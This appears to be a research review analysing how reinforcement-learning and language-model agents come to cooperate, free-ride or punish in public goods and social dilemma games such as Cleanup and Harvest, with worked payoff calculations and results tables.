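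The size of Q-learning's advantage over copying depends on the copying result used for comparison. Copiers started to cooperate at 3.7 in these simulations but at 4.59 in Zheng and colleagues' version. The Q-learning threshold of 3.29 is a much smaller improvement on 3.7 than on 4.59.

### Cooperation from incomplete learning

The Q-learners in Yang and colleagues' comparison contribute too much at low productivity and too little at high productivity. At r = 6, an agent earns more by contributing whatever the others do, yet at least 40 per cent of these agents free-ride. If they haven't learned to contribute where it clearly earns them more, their contributions at lower productivities are poor evidence that they have found an advantage in cooperating. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they made MAPPO's choices more random. Some agents then contributed below r = 5, and the population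 took longer to reach full cooperation above it.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a Q-learner can get stuck in this way. It analyses the donation game, in which each of two players can give up c to give the other b. A two-player public goods game has the same structure. At r = 1.5, for example, a contributor gives the other player 0.75 and loses 0.25 overall.

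Free-riding is the only best response in this game, but two identical Q-learners can reach a point where their value estimates for the two actions are equal and they cooperate most of the time. While both cooperate, they rarely try free-riding, so their estimate for it rises slowly. Once it overtakes the estimate for cooperating, both switch. Now that both free-ride, they update the estimate for free-riding nearly every round, and it falls quickly. Their estimate for cooperating still reflects rounds in which both cooperated, so they soon return to cooperating.

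Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of random choices is below 1 − √(c/b), if the agents start with optimistic enough estimates. In the example with r = 1.5, the limit is 42 per cent. Above the limit, both players learn to free-ride.

Something similar may explain part of the cooperation on Zheng and colleagues' grid. Their agents explore in only 1 per cent of rounds and start with estimates between 0 and 1, while free-riding among free-riders is worth 0. Which action has the higher estimate also keeps changing. But cooperation on the grid disappears when agents care little about the future, and the discount factor does not affect Geng and colleagues' limit. Their proof also covers only two learners with identical estimates, whereas the grid has thousands that start with different ones. Both explanations could be partly right. More exploration would help to tell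 them apart, since contributions that depend on outdated estimates should then disappear.

MAPPO probably avoids the trap because all 40,000 agents train one network together. Each update combines simultaneous experience from contributors and free-riders, so an outdated estimate of free-riding is soon corrected.

In their later review of reinforcement learning in evolutionary games, Zheng and colleagues conclude that cooperation, trust and fairness emerge when agents learn slowly from experience and value the future. But Yang and colleagues' MAPPO agents free-ride at every productivity below 5, even though their discount factor of 0.99 is higher than the 0.9 on Zheng and colleagues' grid. The review also describes a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which slow learners cooperated at a moderate level even when they were short-sighted. Outdated estimates could explain this cooperation, but concern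 for the future can't.

Real pools may contain both learners and copiers. According to the review, studies that mix the two often find a proportion that produces more cooperation than either rule alone. The review also cautions that few experiments have tested whether people learn in the way these models assume, and that other learning rules may reproduce the same behaviour.

### When contributing pays a selfish learner

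A selfish learner has a reason to contribute if doing so increases its own future rewards. Geng and colleagues prove that a pattern of behaviour is stable under Q-learning if each agent, given what the others do, earns strictly more in the long run by following it than by deviating. The same condition applies to actor-critic methods, which include MAPPO.

They apply this to a public goods game with a good state and a degraded state, in which contributions are worth less. The chance that a good state degrades equals the share of free-riders in the group, and it recovers only after a round in which everyone contributes. If productivity is r_A in the good state and r_B in the degraded one, contributing in both states is stable when

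G < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

where γ is the discount factor and γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1.

Geng and colleagues used r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ close to 1. In a group of four, contributing in the good state lowers an agent's immediate payoff by 1 − 2.8/4 = 0.3. If the agent free-rides while the others contribute, the state degrades with a probability of one quarter, and its payoff in the next round falls by 1.6 if that happens. The expected loss of 0.4 exceeds the 0.3 gained by free-riding, so the agent contributes. In a group of five, it would gain 0.44 by free-riding and expect to lose only 0.32, so it free-rides. In the simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

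A service that slows down under heavy use and recovers only when demand falls resembles this game. But to sustain cooperation in a pool of a hundred assistants, r_A + γ(r_A − r_B) would have to exceed 100. A single agent that always free-rides would also defeat the recovery rule by keeping the service permanently degraded. The others would then have no reason to contribute unless r_B exceeded G.

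When two agents meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. Q-learners in Geng and colleagues' repeated donation game learned win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise. An agent that defects once saves c, but both players then defect in the next round, so it loses b − c. The strategy is therefore stable if γ(b − c) exceeds c. With b = 5 and c = 1, as in the simulations, this holds for any discount factor γ above 0.25.

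Reputation can have the same effect among strangers. If agents cooperate only with those in good standing and can see a player's reputation with probability q, cooperation is stable when γq exceeds c/b.

Agents may not find such a pattern even if it is stable. All of these simulations started with agents that preferred to defect, and defecting was also stable. Chance variation in the agents' experience led them to stop defecting. In a simpler game with two stable outcomes, agents that updated their estimates from small samples of rounds switched to cooperation sooner, while those that used large samples kept defecting.

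Some shared resources require coordination more than sacrifice. The review by Zheng and colleagues describes Q-learners in a game where agents decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when a minority attend. With moderate randomness in their choices, agents that gave weight to both past experience and future rewards reached the best possible use of the bar. Most settled into a fixed habit, while one kept switching, which benefited all the others but not itself. With too much randomness, the agents used the bar less efficiently than if they had decided by coin toss. If a service has a fixed capacity and an agent gains nothing by sending requests beyond that capacity, learners may be able to share it without any concern for one another.

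### Selfish learners in large populations

Selfish learning can also lead to cooperation in populations where agents meet in pairs and respond to each other's earlier moves. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) simulated 1,000 agents playing long repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent's strategy was its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each combination of moves. After every encounter, the agent adjusted these probabilities slightly in the direction that would have raised its own payoff most against that partner.

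When agents kept the same partner, most pairs learned to defect, and their average payoff ended close to 1, the payoff from mutual defection. When they changed partners after every encounter, the average payoff fell at first but then rose to 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. Most of these agents at first moved towards defection, but some still reciprocated both cooperation and defection. Once defection was common, these reciprocators gained by cooperating more and forgiving some defections. They also made it profitable for everyone else to cooperate.

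Changing partners doesn't always help. In a game where two players both do better if one of them gives way, fixed pairs came close to the best average payoff, but changing pairs did not. The cooperative outcome also depends on players starting with varied strategies. McAvoy and colleagues point out that if everyone began by always defecting, changing partners would not lead the population out of defection.

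*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) examines what happens when some agents learn faster than others. Each of its 2,500 agents has two probabilities of cooperating, one for when its co-player has just cooperated and one for when its co-player has just defected. At every step, each agent plays all the others and adjusts its two probabilities in the direction that most increases its average payoff. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1.

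When all agents learned at the same rate, they ended up defecting. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, they approached generous tit-for-tat. An agent with this strategy almost always cooperates after its partner cooperates and forgives about half of defections.

Suppose a co-player is 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. One more act of cooperation then loses the agent 0.5 but brings back 0.6 on average, a net gain. If the difference is below 50 points, the agent loses more than it gets back. In a random initial population the average difference is too small, so agents become both less forgiving and less willing to return cooperation. Fast learners change this way early, when slow learners have barely changed. Once most of the population defects, the slow learners stop forgiving but stay mostly willing to return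 cooperation. Enough of them remain strong reciprocators that cooperating again brings a higher reward than defecting.

Variation in learning rates also helped populations recover. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat. In 500 simulations of each kind, populations with varied learning rates always returned to reliably rewarding cooperation, while those with a uniform rate never did. Variation isn't essential, since a little random noise in the updates also led a uniform population to cooperation. It also didn't help when the benefit of cooperation was too low relative to its cost.

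Both studies cover repeated games between two players, not public goods games. A reciprocator in a pair can withhold cooperation from the player who defected, but in a group with a common pot it withholds from everyone. The calculation for pairs extends to a public goods game if each agent's probability of contributing rises in proportion to the share of its co-players who contributed in the previous round. At r = 3, a selfish agent in a group of five gains in the long run by contributing more if this probability is over 44 percentage points higher when all co-players contributed than when none did. In a group of 100, the difference has to exceed 98 points. A few unresponsive agents could then remove the incentive for everyone, much as a single free-rider undermined trust in Janssen and colleagues' larger groups.

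### Fixed contributors can still end up worse off

Even when learning cannot change who contributes, it may change other behaviour that affects the pool. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) simulates 448 contributors and 192 free-riders on a ring of 64 patches. Contributors always produce a resource, wherever they are, and free-riders never do. Both consume the resource and suffer from crowding. Agents use Q-learning only to decide whether to stay or move to a neighbouring patch, and each agent's reward is its own payoff.

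The agents' total payoff averaged 2,199 when they moved at random. It fell to 1,977 when both kinds of agent learned at the same rate, to 1,759 when only contributors learned, and to 1,599 when both learned but contributors learned four times as fast. Contributors learned to move towards richer patches, and because they produce the resource themselves, they gathered in clusters. When only they learned, the benefit from the resource rose by about 2 per cent, while the payoff lost to crowding more than doubled.

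Total production was the same in every case, so a count of contributions would have shown no difference between these pools. Zhang and Zhao recovered much of the loss by penalizing each agent during training for the crowding it imposed on others.

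## Reinforcement learners that are rewarded for others' gains

Agents in the grid games choose between two actions and see the result immediately. Outside such games, helping a group usually takes many small actions, and the benefit comes later. A designer who rewards an agent for others' gains then has to choose the period over which to count those gains, and the agent has to learn how to help as well as whether to help.

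### Cleanup and Harvest

Most research on this problem uses two simple video-game worlds, Cleanup and Harvest. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses versions in which five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only its surroundings and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats.

Cleanup is a public goods game. Apples grow in an orchard, but waste that builds up in a river some distance away slows their growth and eventually stops it. Each episode starts with so much waste that nothing grows. Agents can clean the river, but cleaning earns no reward and takes them away from the apples.

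In Harvest, the agents share a supply of apples that they can exhaust. An empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of regrowing an apple at each step if at least three apples remain nearby, but only a 0.5 per cent chance if one remains. If none remain, the spot stays empty permanently. An agent contributes by leaving apples on the trees, where another agent may take them.

In both worlds an agent can also pay 1 to fine another agent 50.

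Hughes and colleagues trained some agents to cooperate and others to free-ride, and confirmed that both worlds are social dilemmas. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but a free-rider in a cooperative group does even better. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the same pattern when people played Cleanup.

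In Cleanup, unlike in the standard public goods game, somebody has to eat the apples, and nobody can eat and clean at the same time. An agent that never cleans may therefore be exploiting the others or doing its part in a sensible division of labour. Knowing how selfish agents behave among themselves helps us tell whether other-regarding agents have changed a selfish agent's behaviour.

### Comparing rewards over time

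Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion compares payoffs at the end of a game. In Cleanup the agents eat at different moments, so a step-by-step comparison would make whoever had just eaten look rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that fades:

running total = decay factor × previous running total + reward in this step.

The agent's reward at each step follows the same formula, except that the penalties for being behind (α) and ahead (β) depend on the running totals. Hughes and colleagues compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

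Even a β of 0.05 can outweigh the reward for an apple, because the agent incurs the penalty again at every step until the running total has faded. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) later used a decay factor of 0.975 in the same worlds. With that value, the effect of one apple adds up to 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + … = 40. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, an agent that is ahead of everyone else loses 0.05 × 40 = 2 to guilt for an apple worth 1, so it would be better off leaving the apple. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1, so nobody in their model would throw away a payoff merely to be less far ahead.

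### What guilt and envy do

Selfish learners did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. Five guilty agents did well in Cleanup, where two of them did a lot of cleaning. Cleaning reduces guilt because it produces apples for others to eat. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest. Which agent is ahead there depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly, so guilt is a poor signal of whether an agent is overharvesting.

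Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fining a free-rider doesn't clean the river. But in Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that took too many. The four selfish learners did change their behaviour in this case, though the fines cancelled out much of the group's gain.

Both effects disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the social part of the reward. That part seems to work partly by penalizing overharvesting or free-riding immediately, long before the real consequences arrive.

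Guilt works only if most of the group has it. Hughes and colleagues explain this with a short-term calculation. Suppose a cleaner earns c, a free-rider earns the larger amount d, and a share x of a large group cleans. A free-rider whose guilt has weight g then gets

d − g × x × (d − c).

This is less than c only if x exceeds 1/g. With a weight of 2, as in the apple example, half of the group must already be cleaning before a guilty agent prefers to clean. With a weight below 1, the agent never prefers to clean. This matches Fehr and Schmidt's condition for contributing, r/G + β above 1, with r set to 0 because cleaning brings the cleaner nothing in the short term.

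Cooperation is harder to achieve when some agents in the group are selfish. A guilty agent incurs no guilt penalty towards free-riders who earn more than it does. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" and say that cooperation required a uniformly guilty population. Guilt therefore gave selfish learners in Cleanup no reason to change, whereas envious agents in Harvest gave them one by fining them.

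### Free-riding among identical learners

An agent can free-ride on others even if all the agents have the same preference. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of learners in Cleanup and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times in 1,000 steps. In all ten runs with two selfish learners, one became a cleaner and the other a free-rider. The cleaner acted out of self-interest, since an agent whose partner doesn't clean gets apples only if it cleans.

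Pairs that shared their rewards equally also split into a cleaner and a free-rider in all ten runs. To such agents it makes no difference who eats. Wei and colleagues therefore combined concern for the other agent with a preference for equality:

utility = (0.3 × own return^ρ + 0.7 × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1 this is the weighted average with u = 0.7. An agent then prefers its partner getting 10 apples and itself none (utility 7) to each getting 5 (utility 5). At ρ = 0.2, the value that Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, the utility of the unequal split is only 1.7, while that of the equal split is still 5.

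In a harder version of the game, where cleaning failed half the time, both agents with this reward cleaned in nine runs out of ten. These pairs earned 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for pairs that shared rewards and 0.12 for selfish pairs. In the normal version, both agents with this reward cleaned in only six runs. With the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues, both agents cleaned in two runs of the harder version and three of the normal one.

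Newer methods also tend to give every agent the same social rule. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), four learners in Cleanup reached similar returns, although two started near the apples and two near the waste. None of the four was a purely selfish learner that might have exploited the others.

### A team reward in the public goods game

*TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same grid game as the MAPPO experiments, in which each agent plays in five groups at once. It adds a "team utility" to each agent's reward, and a penalty in training if average team utility falls below a minimum. The method closely resembles MAPPO with a local cooperation reward, except that the bonus for contributing depends on what the neighbours do.

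The team utility equals an agent's own payoff in the group centred on it if the agent contributes, and zero if it free-rides. Despite its name, the team utility therefore gives the agent extra reward for contributing alongside other contributors, but none for making its neighbours better off.

A short calculation shows how this changes the incentive. Contributing to five groups changes an agent's own payoff by r − 5. If n of its four neighbours contribute, it also changes the team utility by r(n + 1)/5 − 1. The method adjusts the weights of the two parts during training, but they stay close to one half each. With equal weights, and leaving out the penalty, the agent gains by contributing if

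r > 30 / (n + 6).

The reward makes the agent a conditional cooperator, because the threshold falls from 5 if no neighbour contributes to 3.75 if two do and 3 if all four do.

This roughly fits the experiments. Yang and colleagues ran 50 simulations at each productivity r, and nearly all ended with either everyone or nobody contributing. Everyone contributed in about 12 per cent of runs at r = 3.3, 58 per cent at 3.4, 86 per cent at 3.5, and every run from 3.7 upwards. Selfish learners again needed a productivity of 5.

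Yang and colleagues also describe their agents as more stable against invasion by defectors. But the defectors at the start of a simulation are the same learners with the same reward, placed in a different state. A selfish learner among these agents would still lose by contributing at any r below 5. It would also lower n for its neighbours, which raises the productivity they need.

### Populations with different preferences

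McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, varied preferences within a population. They represent the split of rewards between an agent and the others as an angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The angle is 0° if only the agent earns anything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn. Each agent's preference is a target angle, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the difference between the actual angle and its target.

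The target concerns the shares of reward and not the amounts, so equal small rewards meet a target of 45° as well as equal large ones do. An agent with a target of 0°, which McKee and colleagues treat as selfish, is slightly competitive because it loses a little reward whenever others earn something.

Each population had 30 agents, and training repeatedly drew five at random to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in mixed populations varied around a mean with a standard deviation of 5.6° to 11.3°. The table shows the group's total return and an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same.

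| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
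| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much as uniform populations of altruists, and the earnings were shared far more equally. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned the most in total, but a few agents received most of it. When every agent wants only the others to earn, most of them work, but some still have to collect the food. The median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones in both games.

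McKee and colleagues attribute the advantage to diversity, but the evidence for this is weak. They did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the result in Cleanup could come from the angle itself. They tested both uniform and mixed populations only at a mean of 45°, where mixing made almost no difference in Cleanup and a modest one in HarvestPatch, with large variation between populations. Mixed populations with a wider spread of targets had slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the mean was high. They found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

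The mixtures also covered a narrow range of targets. With a mean of 75° and the widest spread, fewer than one agent in 200 would have a target below 45°, so the most successful populations contained almost no selfish agents. In the one mixed population that McKee and colleagues examined closely in Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and left for the river while apples were still in view. Agents with lower targets, though still fairly altruistic, kept a larger share of the reward and relied partly on the others' cleaning.

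*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) brought together agents whose behavior differs more. Five different language models played versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, in five consecutive trials. These agents adapt in context instead of learning from reward. They were given no social preference, and each saw only its own score.

In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning from trial to trial, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed group collected more apples than any single-model group except the group of five Claude agents. Claude earned far less than it did in the all-Claude group, and the models that cleaned least gained most. Those models relied on Claude's cleaning, but Claude may have cleaned for the same reason as the selfish cleaner in Wei and colleagues' pairs.

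Claude gave up its restraint in Harvest. "Apples held back mostly go to others", it wrote in its notes, and the orchard ran out about as early as in groups of the other models. A lone cooperator can achieve less in Harvest than in the river-cleaning world. An agent that cleans the river makes apples grow whatever the others do, and can eat some of them, but when an agent in Harvest leaves an apple to help the tree regrow, another agent can eat it a moment later. The experiment covered only three versions of each world, so the differences between particular models are less certain than this general contrast between the worlds.

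### Learners that choose their partners

Selfish learners have more reason to cooperate if others can avoid them. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Before each game, an agent sees every other agent's last move and picks a partner, who can't refuse.

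With random pairing, the agents learned to defect. With partner choice, they first learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. Cooperators then received more invitations, and some agents began to retaliate against exploiters. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents played tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last move, and usually cooperated, even though none of them had other-regarding preferences.

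Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) prove in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* that such a change requires agents to differ in how likely they are to cooperate. They study a fixed rule under which two partners stay together only if both cooperated. An agent that cooperates in the first round keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and such partners are more likely than average to cooperate again. Cooperating therefore raises the expected probability that the agent's next-round partner cooperates by the variance of cooperation probabilities in the population.

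Over two rounds, learners therefore move towards cooperation if

b × variance > 2c.

The variance of a probability is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half of the agents always cooperate and the other half never do. With only two rounds, b must then be more than eight times c. Longer interactions lower this requirement. If all agents behave alike, the variance is zero and a kept partner is no better than a new one, so cooperation declines.

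This suggests that adding other-regarding agents to a selfish population could help. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tried many such mixtures, using the same payoffs and a similar form of partner choice. Their 16 learners include selfish agents and four kinds of pro-social agent:

- Utilitarian agents receive the sum of both players' payoffs.
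- Norm-following agents lose 5 if they defect against a partner who cooperated last time.
- Equality agents receive more reward the more equal the two payoffs are.
- Kind agents receive 5 whenever they cooperate.

Four more types have the opposite aims. Each population contained eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other types, and learned for 30,000 episodes.

Cooperation reached about 70 per cent when utilitarian or kind agents were in the majority and about 60 per cent with a norm-following majority. It was lowest when most agents were rewarded for minimising the total payoff. Selfish agents mostly defected in nearly every population, even those dominated by kind or norm-following agents. They cooperated more at first among utilitarian agents, but their cooperation rate then fell to about 10 per cent.

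The exception was the population with a majority of equality agents, where the selfish agent cooperated about 40 per cent of the time. Equality agents get the same reward from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, and they learn to avoid unequal outcomes, so a selfish agent can't reliably exploit them. Although they influenced the selfish agent most, they did not contribute the most, and overall cooperation was lower than with any other pro-social majority.

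The norm-following agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type, although their own reward remained high. They cooperated almost all the time, but when they were in the majority they mostly picked aggressive partners, who exploited them. They picked these partners because their reward penalises defection only against a partner who has cooperated, so an agent that always meets defectors can never break its norm.

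Partner choice did little to penalize selfish agents here. When selfish agents made up half of the population, many other agents picked them about as often as they picked anyone else. The selfish agents often picked utilitarian agents, probably because the utilitarian agents had learned to cooperate even with defectors.

By contrast, the purely selfish population of Anastassacos and colleagues learned to cooperate. Agents that cooperate unconditionally may have undermined cooperation in the mixed populations, because selfish agents with bad reputations could still exploit them. But the mixed populations also contained agents that were rewarded for aggression or inequality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Adding only kind agents to a selfish population would be a better test.

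### When selection sets the reward

The designers fixed the mix of preferences in all these experiments. Tennant and colleagues found that pro-social agents generally earned less than selfish and anti-social ones, which suggests that pro-social agents would become less common if successful agents replaced unsuccessful ones.

Wang and colleagues tested such replacement directly. Each of their 50 agents had a small "reward network" that turned all players' recent rewards into an additional reward for the agent, which learned how to behave from the combined reward. Over a longer period, training copied settings, with small random changes, from agents with high returns to agents with low returns. These returns counted only apples and fines, so a social preference could spread only if it helped the agent that had it earn more.

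With random groups of five, this process did not produce cooperation in Cleanup. Total returns stayed near zero, as they did without any social reward. In Harvest, total returns rose only moderately above the 400 that agents get if everyone eats as fast as possible. According to Wang and colleagues, the reward networks tended to evolve selfishly. The theory of preference evolution predicts this when agents meet at random and can't see one another's preferences.

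Wang and colleagues found two ways to prevent it. The first was to group agents with others that had recently been about equally cooperative, which in Cleanup meant that they had done about the same amount of cleaning. Returns were then very high, because agents that were rewarded for others' gains mostly met each other. Grouping had no effect on agents without a social reward, so the high returns required both grouping and a social reward.

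The second was to give all five agents in an episode the same reward network and to select these networks by the group's total return. The part of each agent that chose its actions still competed on individual return. Even when groups were random, this worked as well as grouping similar agents or using the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. The networks that evolved for Cleanup were simple and rewarded agents directly when others received rewards. Those for Harvest were more complex, perhaps because agents there also had to respond to others that took too many apples.

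Selfish learners did not become cooperative through contact with caring ones in either case. Grouping kept the two kinds apart, and the shared network meant that no group contained both. A company that trains all the agents in a pool could give them a shared reward in this way. On a service open to agents from many developers, each developer chooses its own reward, as in the version of the experiment where selfishness prevailed.

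## Whether artificial agents punish free-riders, and what punishment does

In Fehr and Gächter's laboratory games, people paid to punish free-riders, and contributions then rose. AI agents could depart from this pattern in three ways. They might never give up any of their own payoff to punish others. They might punish contributors instead of free-riders, as some players in Athens and Muscat did. Or they might punish free-riders without getting them to contribute more.

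Many experiments on AI agents build one of these steps into the agents or the rules and measure only what follows. If fines restore cooperation in such an experiment, the result is not evidence that an agent would have chosen to impose them.

### Why reinforcement learners rarely learn to punish

In the five-player game with a productivity of 3, suppose a contributor gives up 0.7 to reduce a free-rider's payoff by 0.7. If the free-rider contributes from then on, the punisher gains 0.6 in every later round and recovers its loss within two rounds, so even a selfish agent would punish if it could foresee this.

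A learner has to find out by trial and error whether punishing is worthwhile. The free-rider is usually a learner too, and may need many fines before it changes. If it needs fifty, the punisher loses 35 before gaining anything, and by then the punisher has probably learned not to punish. Standard algorithms also credit an action only with rewards that follow within the same episode (one run of the game), but the free-rider mostly changes its behavior in later episodes. The three other players also gain 0.6 a round without punishing, so each learner does best if another one punishes.

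Learning agents also begin by acting more or less at random. At first they fine contributors as often as free-riders, so agents lose the same amount to fines whether they contribute or not, and have no reason to change. Punishment works only after agents have learned to fine free-riders, and they have little reason to learn this while their fines don't change what others do.

The envious agents that Hughes and colleagues trained in Harvest did learn to punish, because a fine immediately narrowed a gap they disliked.

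Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, gave several existing kinds of learner an action that reduces another agent's reward as well as their own. In one test, two agents collected coins of two colours. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners kept taking each other's coins. LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its actions change what others learn, reduced this only partly. Agents that mixed their rewards with each other's stopped, but more slowly than agents using the paper's proposed method.

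Another method trained a separate network to decide whom to punish and rewarded it for the whole group's gains. This removes the incentive to leave punishment to others, but the network did not learn to punish effectively either. The delay therefore seems to be a separate obstacle. Giving agents a bonus for punishing made things worse. In the coin game, one pair trained this way ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

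### Punishment by formula

In Tang and colleagues' own method, a fixed formula determines punishment, rather than the learning agent. Each agent first trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would hurt its own reward most. It learns this from the game, without anyone labelling actions as free-riding. The formula then imposes a fine on any action to which the network gives a higher probability than chance, and the fine grows with that probability. Imposing fines reduces the agent's own reward, but it cannot learn to stop.

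In the five-player game, a free-rider that starts contributing gives up 0.4 and escapes a fine from each of its four co-players. If each fine is δ, it gains by contributing when

4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1.

What an agent spends on punishing should not affect whether it contributes, because it spends the same either way. In the experiments, all agents contributed when the fine was 0.3 or more, even if imposing it cost 1.4. At a fine of 0.2, they all contributed only if punishing cost 0.4 or less, so a high cost can still hinder learning.

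The threshold of 0.1 also assumes that all four co-players punish, and it rises to 0.4 if only one does. If only one developer's agents punished free-riders in a shared pool, they would need to impose much heavier fines.

The benefit of punishment depended on choosing the right targets. Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one, so that agents still punished but picked their targets badly. In a game where four agents must clear snow for everyone's benefit, the group's total reward fell from 120 to 32. In a hunting game that requires cooperation, it fell from 19 to almost nothing.

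The formula also makes an agent punish less often when its earlier fines have not reduced free-riding. This saves money, but it lets a free-rider that never reacts outlast the punishment. Agents programmed always to free-ride were punished often at first and then less often. An assistant with fixed instructions to take as much as it can would benefit in the same way.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LMFPPO-UBP*, take punishment out of the agents' hands altogether. Their learners play on the same kind of grid as the MAPPO agents, with five overlapping groups each. The environment deducts 0.5 from a free-rider's reward for every neighbour that contributes, and nobody pays for this. With n contributing neighbours, an agent loses 5 − r by contributing to its five groups and escapes a fine of 0.5n, so it gains by contributing if

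r > 5 − 0.5n.

The productivity threshold is 5 if no neighbour contributes, 4 if two do and 3 if all four do. In 50 runs at each productivity with the fine, almost no agents contributed at 4.0 and nearly all did at 4.3. Without the fine, the switch came at about 5. At a productivity of 4.3, all the learners contributed within about 20 training steps when the environment fined free-riders, but without the fine none contributed in the end. At the same productivity, about 68 per cent of agents contributed under copying and 45 per cent under Q-learning.

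The formula predicts a threshold slightly above 4 if about half of each agent's neighbours contribute early on, as they would if untrained agents choose nearly at random. Near-random early choices probably also explain why cooperation emerged at a productivity of 4.5 even when every agent started as a free-rider. Heavier fines lowered the threshold further, but not reliably. With a fine of 1.1 per neighbour, everyone contributed at a productivity of 3.0 but nobody did at 3.1.

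Yang and colleagues say that Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion inspired their fine. But the environment imposes the fine, so the agents don't need to be averse to inequity themselves. There is also no second-order free-rider problem, because no agent has to give up reward to punish others. On a shared service, the equivalent would be an operator that slows down the heaviest users. Learners respond to such a rule because it changes their reward.

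### Small language models in the human experiment

Language models might not need to discover punishment by trial and error, because their training text describes how people use it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in the game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter used. Four copies of one model played for ten rounds, with the same stakes as Fehr and Gächter's players. In one version, each agent could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and the target didn't learn who assigned it.

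| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

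The option to punish raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions at every model size. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more also received more punishment, which would discourage contributing.

Only the largest model clearly punished agents more for contributing less. If the last column counts punishment points, each token an agent held back drew 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 in fines on average but saved it only 0.6. Free-riding would then have been slightly unprofitable, yet contributions didn't rise. Better targeting might not have raised them unless the agents also responded to the fines.

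People who punish contributors may be taking revenge for fines they received earlier. Teo found almost no sign of this in the models. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors even in the first round, when there were no earlier fines to avenge. Teo concludes that such models pick out the most conspicuous contributor by reflex. This conclusion doesn't fit the 7-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors more in the first round and high contributors more only later.

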